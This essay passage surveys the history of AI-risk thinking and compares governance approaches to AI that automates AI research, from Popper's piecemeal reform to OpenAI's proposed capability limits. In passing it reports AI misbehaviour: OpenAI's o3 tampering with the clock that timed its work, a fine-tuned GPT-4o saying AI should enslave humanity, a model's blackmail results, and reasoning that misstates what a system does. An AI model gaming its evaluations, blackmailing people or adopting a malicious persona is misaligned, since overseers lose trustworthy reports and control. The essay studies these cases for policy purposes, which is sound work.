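Bostrom's machine that paralyses people's faces is hard to imagine now, because any chatbot can explain why nobody would want that. Drexler anticipated this in his 2018 talk. He expected developers to build models that predict what people would think of an action, if only because companies would want to sell people things. A system could consult such a model before acting. He recalled a remark by Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, that the classic stories assume "superintelligence without common sense".

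Bostrom partly anticipated this. He wrote that a machine might fully understand what its makers meant and not care, and o3's answers to METR are a small example. But the early theorists mostly expected that even describing human values to a machine would be extremely difficult. They did not expect developers to get a fairly good description from ordinary text, with little extra effort, years before the machines became powerful. Because developers did get one, people can now give a system instructions in plain English, and researchers can read much of its reasoning, though the reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect what the system does.

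Training on text also brought problems that nobody had derived from the idea of a rational agent pursuing a goal. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. It seems to have learned to play a malicious character, which a theorist who started from a chess robot had no reason to look for.

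The Machine Intelligence Research Institute relied most heavily on abstract work. Its mathematicians studied how an ideal agent should reason about itself and about mathematical facts it had not yet proved. Their *Logical Induction* (2016) was a respectable result on the second problem, but developers didn't use it to make language models safer. In 2017 the institute began a new line of research, much of which it kept private. In December 2020 it announced that this research had "largely failed", because neither Eliezer Yudkowsky nor Nate Soares, its two senior figures, had enough hope in it to continue. In 2024 it shifted its main focus to persuading governments to stop the development of superintelligence, since it no longer expected technical work to succeed in time.

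The institute blamed the difficulty of the problem rather than its abstract method, and it may be right. But other researchers with the same worries did better by working on existing systems. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a program. They repeatedly showed a person two short clips and asked which looked better, and about 900 such judgments were enough. Developers later used the same method to turn language models into helpful assistants, and it remains one of the main ways of making them follow instructions. Critics of abstraction can fairly cite this as evidence that working on existing systems is the better method, though the researchers chose the problem because they feared what advanced AI might do.

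### Tarleton's small team

In the comments on *Still More on Superlativity*, Nick Tarleton told Carrico that social forces matter less if a few people can build a decisive technology alone. He imagined it being built by "a small number of skilled people with an easily attainable level of resources", and thought that molecular nanotechnology and general AI were probably not far from that case.

Small teams supplied some of the most important ideas in AI. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards, and their win drew the field towards such networks. Eight people at Google wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. But turning these ideas into the strongest systems took resources that no small group has. Sam Altman said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Cottier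 and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

The Chinese company DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model in 2024 covered only the final run. It left out earlier experiments, salaries and the thousands of chips the company already had, so it doesn't show that advanced AI can be developed with few resources. Molecular nanotechnology has also needed substantial resources, though on a smaller scale, since it took 47 authors and a well-equipped laboratory to place a few carbon atoms.

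Tarleton was wrong about who would build the technology first, so his argument for setting social forces aside fails. A company that needs billions of dollars also needs investors, chip factories, electricity and a friendly government, and each of these gives other people some power over what the company does.

He had also mentioned a different route, in which large organisations develop a technology at great expense and smaller groups then hack it. That prediction has proved much more accurate. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers a network learns in training, and someone leaked them online within about a week. Several companies have since deliberately published the weights of strong models. A small team can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it without asking anyone, though the team still depends on the large company that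 trained it.

Utilitarian made the best guess in that discussion, listing Google, Microsoft, Peter Thiel and national militaries among those who might gather enough talent to produce human-level AI within a few decades. Google and Microsoft became two of the largest companies in AI, and Thiel helped fund two of the most important laboratories.

### The subculture and the laboratories

Carrico had written in the same thread that futurists "should have at best a negligible and accidental hand" in producing the outcomes they imagine. He wrote "should" rather than "will" because he was thinking of the success of market fundamentalism. But he also held that social struggle is too complex and unpredictable for a subculture to get the particular future it wants.

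The subculture had an appreciable influence on AI. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and received a prize from the Singularity Institute for his work. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. That summer Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, and used the occasion to meet Thiel, who had been funding the institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first important investor. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million.

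Fear of Google's lead then helped to create OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk, who had been recommending Bostrom's book, that people almost certainly could not stop AI and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI that December as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Thiel and others. In 2021 several former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic, partly to put more weight on safety. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's writing had convinced of the danger, led its first large funding round, of $124 million.

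In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted OpenAI shut down, so "more than anyone else" may be an exaggeration. But the specific claims about DeepMind and OpenAI are consistent with the other evidence.

In the year that Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, Richard Jones described how such influence could work. Carrico quotes him in *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms* as saying that the very rich of Silicon Valley treated transhumanist claims with respect, and that people could make a good living by telling them what they wanted to hear. This explains some of the funding, but it doesn't fit Tallinn or the early Musk very well, because they were paying people who told them that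 the technology might kill everyone.

The other half of Carrico's claim has held up. DeepMind's founders negotiated for years for more independence from Google and did not get it. OpenAI received only about $130 million in donations, far less than its pledges, so it created a for-profit arm and turned to Microsoft for funding. Its board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within days. People from the subculture helped to start these laboratories, but they could not keep control of them once the work required billions of dollars from outside.

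### Whether the warnings started the race

This history supports the most serious charge against the people who prepared early, that they brought the danger closer. Each new laboratory began partly because its founders feared the previous one. Preparing could plausibly cause a disaster in this way, and even a small chance of that can cancel its whole expected benefit.

Christiano and colleagues developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for safety, but it also made ChatGPT pleasant to use, and ChatGPT set off the commercial AI race in late 2022. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that RLHF was the obvious next step, that others would soon have taken it, and that safety researchers needed it before they could tackle harder problems.

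Without the preparers, somebody would probably still have built powerful language models, perhaps a few years later. The picture-recognition contest, the transformer and the graphics cards owed little to fears of superintelligence, and Google had been building a large AI group since 2011. Governments might have made good use of the extra years. But the companies would probably also have employed fewer people who worried about shutdown and deception, and might not have published tests that embarrassed them. The preparers' case for having done good depends on which effect was larger, and nobody can say with much confidence.

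The charge has become sharper as the companies have grown. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories.

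Anthropic had argued in its general defence, *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), that some of the most important safety research requires the most capable models, and that a company at the frontier can influence governments and the rest of the industry. There is evidence for both points. Anthropic published the blackmail results for its own model and let METR's researchers work inside the company for three months. After it promised in 2023 to hold back models that it could not make safe enough, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own safety frameworks.

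Dropping the promise to pause weakens that defence considerably. The promise mattered because it would have bound Anthropic even if its rivals continued, and it was the clearest difference between a company that joins the race to make it safer and any other competitor. If competition is a good enough reason to give up the promise, anyone could have foreseen that reason in 2021, because the founders had just left a laboratory that began as a nonprofit answer to Google and had taken $1 billion from Microsoft within four years.

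## Other ways to prepare

Critics of abstract preparation need to offer a better method, because people with no alternative may sensibly stick with a bad one. Carrico offered his archive of solved public problems but never explained how to choose which problems to solve. Other writers have given more definite advice, which depends on what they assume about the future, above all on whether people will notice a mistake early enough to correct it.

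To compare them, suppose a government in late 2026 has to decide what to do about AI that automates AI research. It knows Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading about 26 per cent of the company's research and development by August, but it does not know whether progress will keep speeding up. It could demand information, restrict the work, strengthen the country's defences, negotiate with other governments, or wait.

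### Reforming one thing at a time

Karl Popper, who denied that anyone could predict the course of history, also described how to govern without such predictions. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he contrasted utopian engineers, who draw up a blueprint of the good society and work towards it, with piecemeal engineers, who look for the worst evils people suffer now and try to remove them. Piecemeal engineers design single institutions, such as unemployment insurance or courts of arbitration.

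Popper thought people who disagree about the ideal society can usually agree that hunger and disease are bad. If a reform of one institution fails, the damage is limited, and officials can find out why the reform failed because they have not changed everything else at the same time. Utopian planners expect people to suffer on the way to the goal, so they tend to dismiss or silence complaints, even though they need them to find their mistakes.

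Air travel became safe in roughly this piecemeal way, without anyone needing a plan for perfect aviation. Investigators study a crash and trace it to a cause, such as metal fatigue or a faulty cargo door, and regulators make airlines fix it.

A government that followed Popper would start with problems that AI research has already had. METR caught OpenAI's o3 tampering with the clock that timed its work, and a research assistant that fakes results is a problem for any laboratory that relies on it. Officials could require companies to report such cases and to have a person approve any change an AI makes to its successor's training. After six months, they could check whether the rules had helped uncover any problems.

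Piecemeal reform works only if people can see their mistakes and survive them. A plane crash may kill hundreds of people, but it leaves investigators alive to study the wreckage. The government also has to act faster than the problem grows. If officials take eighteen months to notice a fault and change a rule, companies working at ten times their old pace make what used to be fifteen years of progress in the meantime. A rule written for the AI of 2011 would be little use today. Piecemeal reform can therefore fail even if every reform is sensible.

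### Anticipatory governance

The political scientist David Guston wanted societies to notice and steer new technologies earlier. He directed the nanotechnology centre at Arizona State University, and he defined anticipatory governance as a broad capacity in society to manage such technologies "while such management is still possible". It does not rely on one prediction. Urueña describes its four elements:

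- *Foresight*: people imagine several plausible futures in order to think harder about what they are doing now.
- *Engagement*: members of the public and other groups exchange knowledge and views with specialists.
- *Integration*: social scientists and humanists work with engineers and natural scientists while the research is going on.
- *Ensemblisation*: organisers combine these activities so that each informs the others.

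Guston's centre tried this with nanotechnology. In March 2008 it helped run a forum in which 74 people at six American sites discussed using nanotechnology and related sciences to enhance human abilities. The participants generally wanted public money to go to treating illness before enhancing the healthy. Erik Fisher, a colleague of Guston's, had earlier spent long periods in an engineering laboratory in Colorado, where he regularly asked researchers what they were doing, why, and what they might do instead. The researchers changed some of their materials and safety practices as a result.

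Fisher's result is modest but encouraging, because the researchers made the changes while their work was still easy to alter, and nobody had to forecast anything. It is harder to show that the forum affected any policy.

For automated AI research, the government could place people like Fisher in the laboratories to ask staff which decisions they were handing over to machines. It could also ask panels of citizens how much of the research people should keep doing themselves. This would work only if companies let outsiders in, and if a habit of thinking about imagined futures helped people deal with the real one. Citizens would also need weeks to learn about the subject, which may have changed by the time they report.

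### Nordmann and the illusion of control

Alfred Nordmann, who had criticised speculative ethics in 2007, later questioned anticipatory governance. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he describes physics students who ran across a basketball court and tried to drop a ball onto a marked spot. They knew about inertia, but many let go directly above the spot, and the ball carried past it. Basketball players get this right without the theory. Nordmann concludes that being good at anticipating does not depend on knowing the future.

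He accepts preparing for surprises in today's world. Firefighters can train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear power plant, because aircraft and nuclear plants exist and similar accidents have happened. But he thinks nobody can anticipate a world transformed by a new technology, because that world would depend on discoveries nobody has made and, as he argued in 2007, its people would have different values.

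Nordmann also thinks that trying to anticipate such a world fosters a dangerous illusion that people can control a historical process, when that process results from a jumble of intentions, accidents and politics. He sees this illusion even in efforts to solve the Collingridge dilemma by picking the right moment to intervene. Focusing too much on the future can also make people overlook the present. According to Nordmann, policymakers were so sure that the latest science would determine the world's energy supply that fracking, an old idea, took them by surprise.

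In a reply that *NanoEthics* accepted in December 2021, Urueña argues that Nordmann defines anticipation too narrowly. People can try to predict what will happen, but they can also choose a goal and plan towards it, explore several futures to widen their options, or examine other people's visions and ask who promotes them and who benefits. Guston and his colleagues explicitly reject prediction as a basis for governing technology, and Nordmann himself recommends examining visions. Urueña says planners fall for the illusion of control if they treat a scenario as a fixed target that rigid rules will reach, but they can also treat it as a rough guide with no guarantee of success.

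Urueña is right about what Guston's school intends. But Nordmann also worries about what happens when busy people use these methods, and a better definition cannot settle that. A minister who receives four scenarios may ask which one is most likely and plan only for it. To find out whether the exercises create false confidence, someone would have to compare how quickly officials who had taken part and officials who had not changed course when events surprised them.

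The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Nordmann also wants vigilance, adaptive institutions and quick social learning. In AI research, he could support a drill for the theft of a powerful model, or for a research agent that falsifies its results, because research agents are already in use. He would object if the government tried to design an economy for the years after an intelligence explosion.

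### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a more detailed programme in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Researchers may improve AI quickly, but companies have to invent products, and customers have to test those products and reorganise their work. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt AI especially slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and to spend much of their working time supervising AI.

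They recognise that other experts expect superintelligence soon, and that nobody can give a trustworthy probability that would settle the dispute. A policy that is right on one view could be disastrous on the other. For example, a government might allow only a few licensed companies to develop advanced AI. If superintelligence is near, this could keep it out of dangerous hands. If it is not, the policy would concentrate power needlessly and make everyone depend on a few companies' security.

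They therefore recommend resilience, which means acting now so that society can cope with unexpected developments later. A government can require companies to disclose risks and report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and hire more people who understand AI. It can also strengthen defences against hacking and epidemics, which are useful whether or not AI is involved. Most of this would be worth doing even if AI progress stopped, so it is consistent with the arguments in Carrico's archive.

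Relying on resilience still means assuming that future harm will come in amounts defenders can absorb and learn from. If one system could overcome many defences at once, stronger defences would help less, and preventing anyone from building it would matter more.

In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. That November, they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters from *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI able to do almost everything people do would not be a normal technology if it were developed and put to use in the near future. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

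Forecasts of slow adoption have been good for the economy as a whole, where AI's effects on output and employment are still small. But they are least reliable for AI research, because an AI company can start using its own new research agent the day it finishes it, without having to persuade a hospital, a regulator or an insurer. A government that generally expects slow adoption should therefore watch AI laboratories much more closely than other workplaces.

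### Targeted and broad attempts

Broad preparation, such as building resilience, improves institutions, knowledge or defences to help whatever happens, while targeted preparation aims at one foreseen outcome. In a 2013 talk, the philosopher Nick Beckstead compared broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future. His examples of broad attempts included improving education and the incentives of academic researchers, while a search for dangerous asteroids is clearly targeted. In his doctoral thesis of the same year, he argued that the far future matters overwhelmingly, but that this does not automatically favour work on particular catastrophes, because ordinary improvements might also change where civilisation ends up.

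Broad work can help with dangers nobody has thought of, and people can usually see whether it is succeeding. However, millions of people already work on education and science, so one more person may add little. Broad progress can also speed up a danger, as faster computers did for AI. Targeted work often has more effect per person because few others are doing it, but it may be useless if the danger takes an unexpected form.

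Some invented figures illustrate how these considerations balance. Suppose a broad programme reduces the total risk of catastrophe by 2 per cent. For the same money, a targeted programme would reduce one danger by 20 per cent if that danger takes the form the planners expected. Let *s* be the danger's share of the total risk and *f* the chance that it takes the expected form. The targeted programme reduces the total risk by 0.2 × *s* × *f*.

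| Danger | *s* | *f* | Targeted programme | Broad programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and well understood | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8% | 2% |
| Large but poorly understood | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1% | 2% |
| Small and well understood | 0.05 | 1 | 1% | 2% |

On these figures, targeted work is better when *s* × *f* exceeds 0.1. A targeted programme against a small danger can also be worthwhile if it cheaply removes nearly all of that danger, as the asteroid survey could.

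A danger can move from one row to another. In 2007, even someone who thought AI was the largest risk had little idea what form it would take, so *f* was low and broad work was probably the better choice. By 2026, companies were using AI agents to do AI research, and officials could examine them. The government in the example therefore has a much better reason to choose targeted work than Carrico's readers had. It would be wise not to spend everything on targeted work, since the next stage may look different.

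### Opportunities that close early

The strongest recent case for early preparation is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they replay the history of the twentieth century at ten times the speed, while people still think at their normal pace. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

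MacAskill and Moorhouse are partly answering others who expect superintelligence, many of whom think that only alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the right goals, needs work now. They argue that if alignment fails, nothing else will matter, and if it succeeds, superintelligent AI can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. For example, they see little sense in spending much more on searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better. They think nanotechnology can wait too, because they expect it to come late in the process, though they would like at least a few people to develop expertise in it. So although they take extreme technologies very seriously, they see limited value today in the kind of work that the Foresight Institute began in 1999.

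They think other problems cannot wait, because some will arrive before an AI that could solve them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country or a company, and would then control the superintelligence that came later.

Precedents can also become hard to change. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. The last important international agreement on outer space has hardly changed in nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements by around 2027. Some preparation is slow. It takes years for negotiators to agree a treaty or for officials to learn a subject, and voters may have to wait years to replace a bad leader.

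Their most original argument is that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each fear losing a race to superintelligence, and one of them expects a 20 per cent chance of winning everything. A guaranteed 20 per cent share would give that country the same average outcome, but it would be worth more than the gamble if each additional gain in power and wealth matters less than the one before. For example, if value grows with the square root of a country's percentage share, the guarantee is worth √20, or about 4.5, and the gamble is worth 0.2 × √100 = 2. A country that has already won no longer has this reason to share.

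The winner will also have little reason to keep an earlier promise, and the loser may be unable to enforce one. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible would be very hard, and suggest that AI might help. Their argument is a good reason to start negotiating early, but a government should not count on the winner keeping the deal.

Their proposals range from ordinary administrative reform to rules for beings that may never exist.

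| Proposal | Broad or targeted | Useful even without an intelligence explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| Let civil servants use the best AI models, and train them | Broad | Yes |
| Build AI tools that check claims and make forecasts | Broad | Yes |
| Hire more technical experts into government | Broad | Yes |
| Decide what an AI should do if a president's order may break the constitution | Targeted | Somewhat |
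| Restrict claims to resources in space | Targeted | Somewhat |
| Work out what rights digital minds should have | Targeted | Only if such minds are possible |
| Agree on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion | Targeted | Hardly |

The broad proposals are compatible with much of what the critics argue. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that decision-makers in 1925 could not have foreseen the next century in detail, and that people today should be equally humble. They favour measures that improve decisions in general, along with targeted ones that look good in many possible futures. Carrico could support most of the first three proposals in the table without believing in superintelligence.

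They also say that little is lost if much of this preparation turns out to be unnecessary, and compare it to home insurance, which people can't buy once they see smoke. The comparison fits training civil servants, but not everything they discuss. One of their ideas for making the fastest period less chaotic is to start the intelligence explosion earlier, so that the change is spread over more years. Another is for the United States and its allies to build a strong lead and then slow down. If either idea is wrong, acting on it will have hastened the danger or intensified the race, and nobody can undo that.

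They also want to help responsible people gain power and to hinder irresponsible ones. Somebody has to judge who is responsible, so the objection to small groups applies again. Their suggestion that AI researchers could jointly refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines is more attractive, because the researchers would be withholding their own labour.

The trigger point matters most to the government in the example. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest setting it where AI has automated 50 per cent of the labour of machine-learning researchers, so that people can't keep getting used to one small advance after another. But whether AI has reached that point depends heavily on how officials measure labour. Claude's 26 per cent share at Anthropic is roughly halfway to the trigger, yet the company's interactive agents already accounted for 86 per cent of total hours worked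 in August. The second figure covers the whole company and doesn't measure the quality of the work, but a company that wanted to deny having reached the trigger could easily choose the lower number. The government would have to define its measure in advance and have its own inspectors apply it.

### Limits that rise with safeguards

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed its own stepwise approach in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's abilities grow. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly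 aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

A limit needs a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed one eight days earlier and published OpenAI's own figures. Perplexity describes how well a language model predicts text that it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability. Researchers take the probability *p* that it gave to the one that actually came next, and average −ln *p* over the whole text. This average is the loss, and

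perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were picking at random from eight words. A better model that gives the correct word 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text.

The plan resembles Popper's in that companies would take one step and check the result before taking another. It also concerns systems that engineers can test, unlike the Foresight Institute's rules for replicators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures and quotes a METR employee who prefers it to a limit on computing power. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently, which a limit on computing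 power would miss.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offers to work on shared measures and says companies must avoid letting AI improve itself repeatedly without human oversight. He calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well.

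Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A company could therefore make a jump of that size without approaching a cap on pretraining. Such a cap would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. When developers reward a model for high scores, it may learn to get them by cheating, as o3 did with the clock. Companies could also use the time before the next threshold to find better ways of training, then advance faster once they were allowed to continue.

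Combining several measures could reduce these problems, but it is harder to settle who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive, since a company that had to demonstrate its safeguards might have to wait a long time. But if companies judge their own safeguards, each has a reason to approve them quickly whenever a rival is catching up. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause shows that a voluntary commitment may not hold under that pressure. Companies should help design the tests because they know their systems best, but they are badly placed to judge the results.

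### What the government could do

The table shows what each approach implies for a government facing automated AI research. Some entries are inferences, because most of these writers did not address that situation.

| Measure | Piecemeal reform | Anticipatory governance | Resilience | MacAskill and Moorhouse | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out how much research AI is doing, and what goes wrong | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
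| Ask the public how much of the work people should keep | useful | essential | useful | useful | not required |
| Set a threshold before any serious harm occurs | only for a known fault | if public deliberation supports it | reluctantly | yes | yes |
| Let companies decide when to cross the threshold | no | no | no | no | possibly |

All of them would want the government to know what happens inside the laboratories. This requires reports from the companies, inspectors who can check them, and officials who understand the findings. Such oversight costs little compared with what the companies spend, and a later government can easily undo it. It would still be useful if AI progress slowed down, because the inspectors would find faults in existing systems.

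They disagree about whether to restrict automated research before it has caused serious harm. Someone who expects mistakes to be small and correctable will want to see the harm first, because an early restriction may target the wrong thing and protect large companies from competition, but waiting is unacceptable to anyone who expects the first serious mistake to be irreversible. More information about today's systems will narrow the disagreement but not end it, because the disagreement is about systems that do not exist yet.

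The government can avoid part of the choice by passing a conditional law. After a public debate, the legislature could set rules that apply only once inspectors find that AI is doing more than a stated share of a company's research. From then on, a person would have to approve each new training run, and outside testers would have to finish their work before the next one starts. Nobody would have to predict when the rules will be needed. Officials could respond within weeks instead of spending eighteen months on new legislation, which addresses the main weakness of piecemeal reform. If the law expired after two or three years, the legislature would have to correct it or let it lapse.

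Such a law would be targeted preparation, and it could fail as targeted preparation often does. Legislators might choose a share that companies can stay under by relabelling the work, or the dangerous step might come from a company too small for anyone to inspect. The law would also bind only companies within the country's reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such regulation would probably need international agreement to work, because it could otherwise give an advantage to countries that ignored it. The government would therefore have to start negotiating well before its inspectors found anything.
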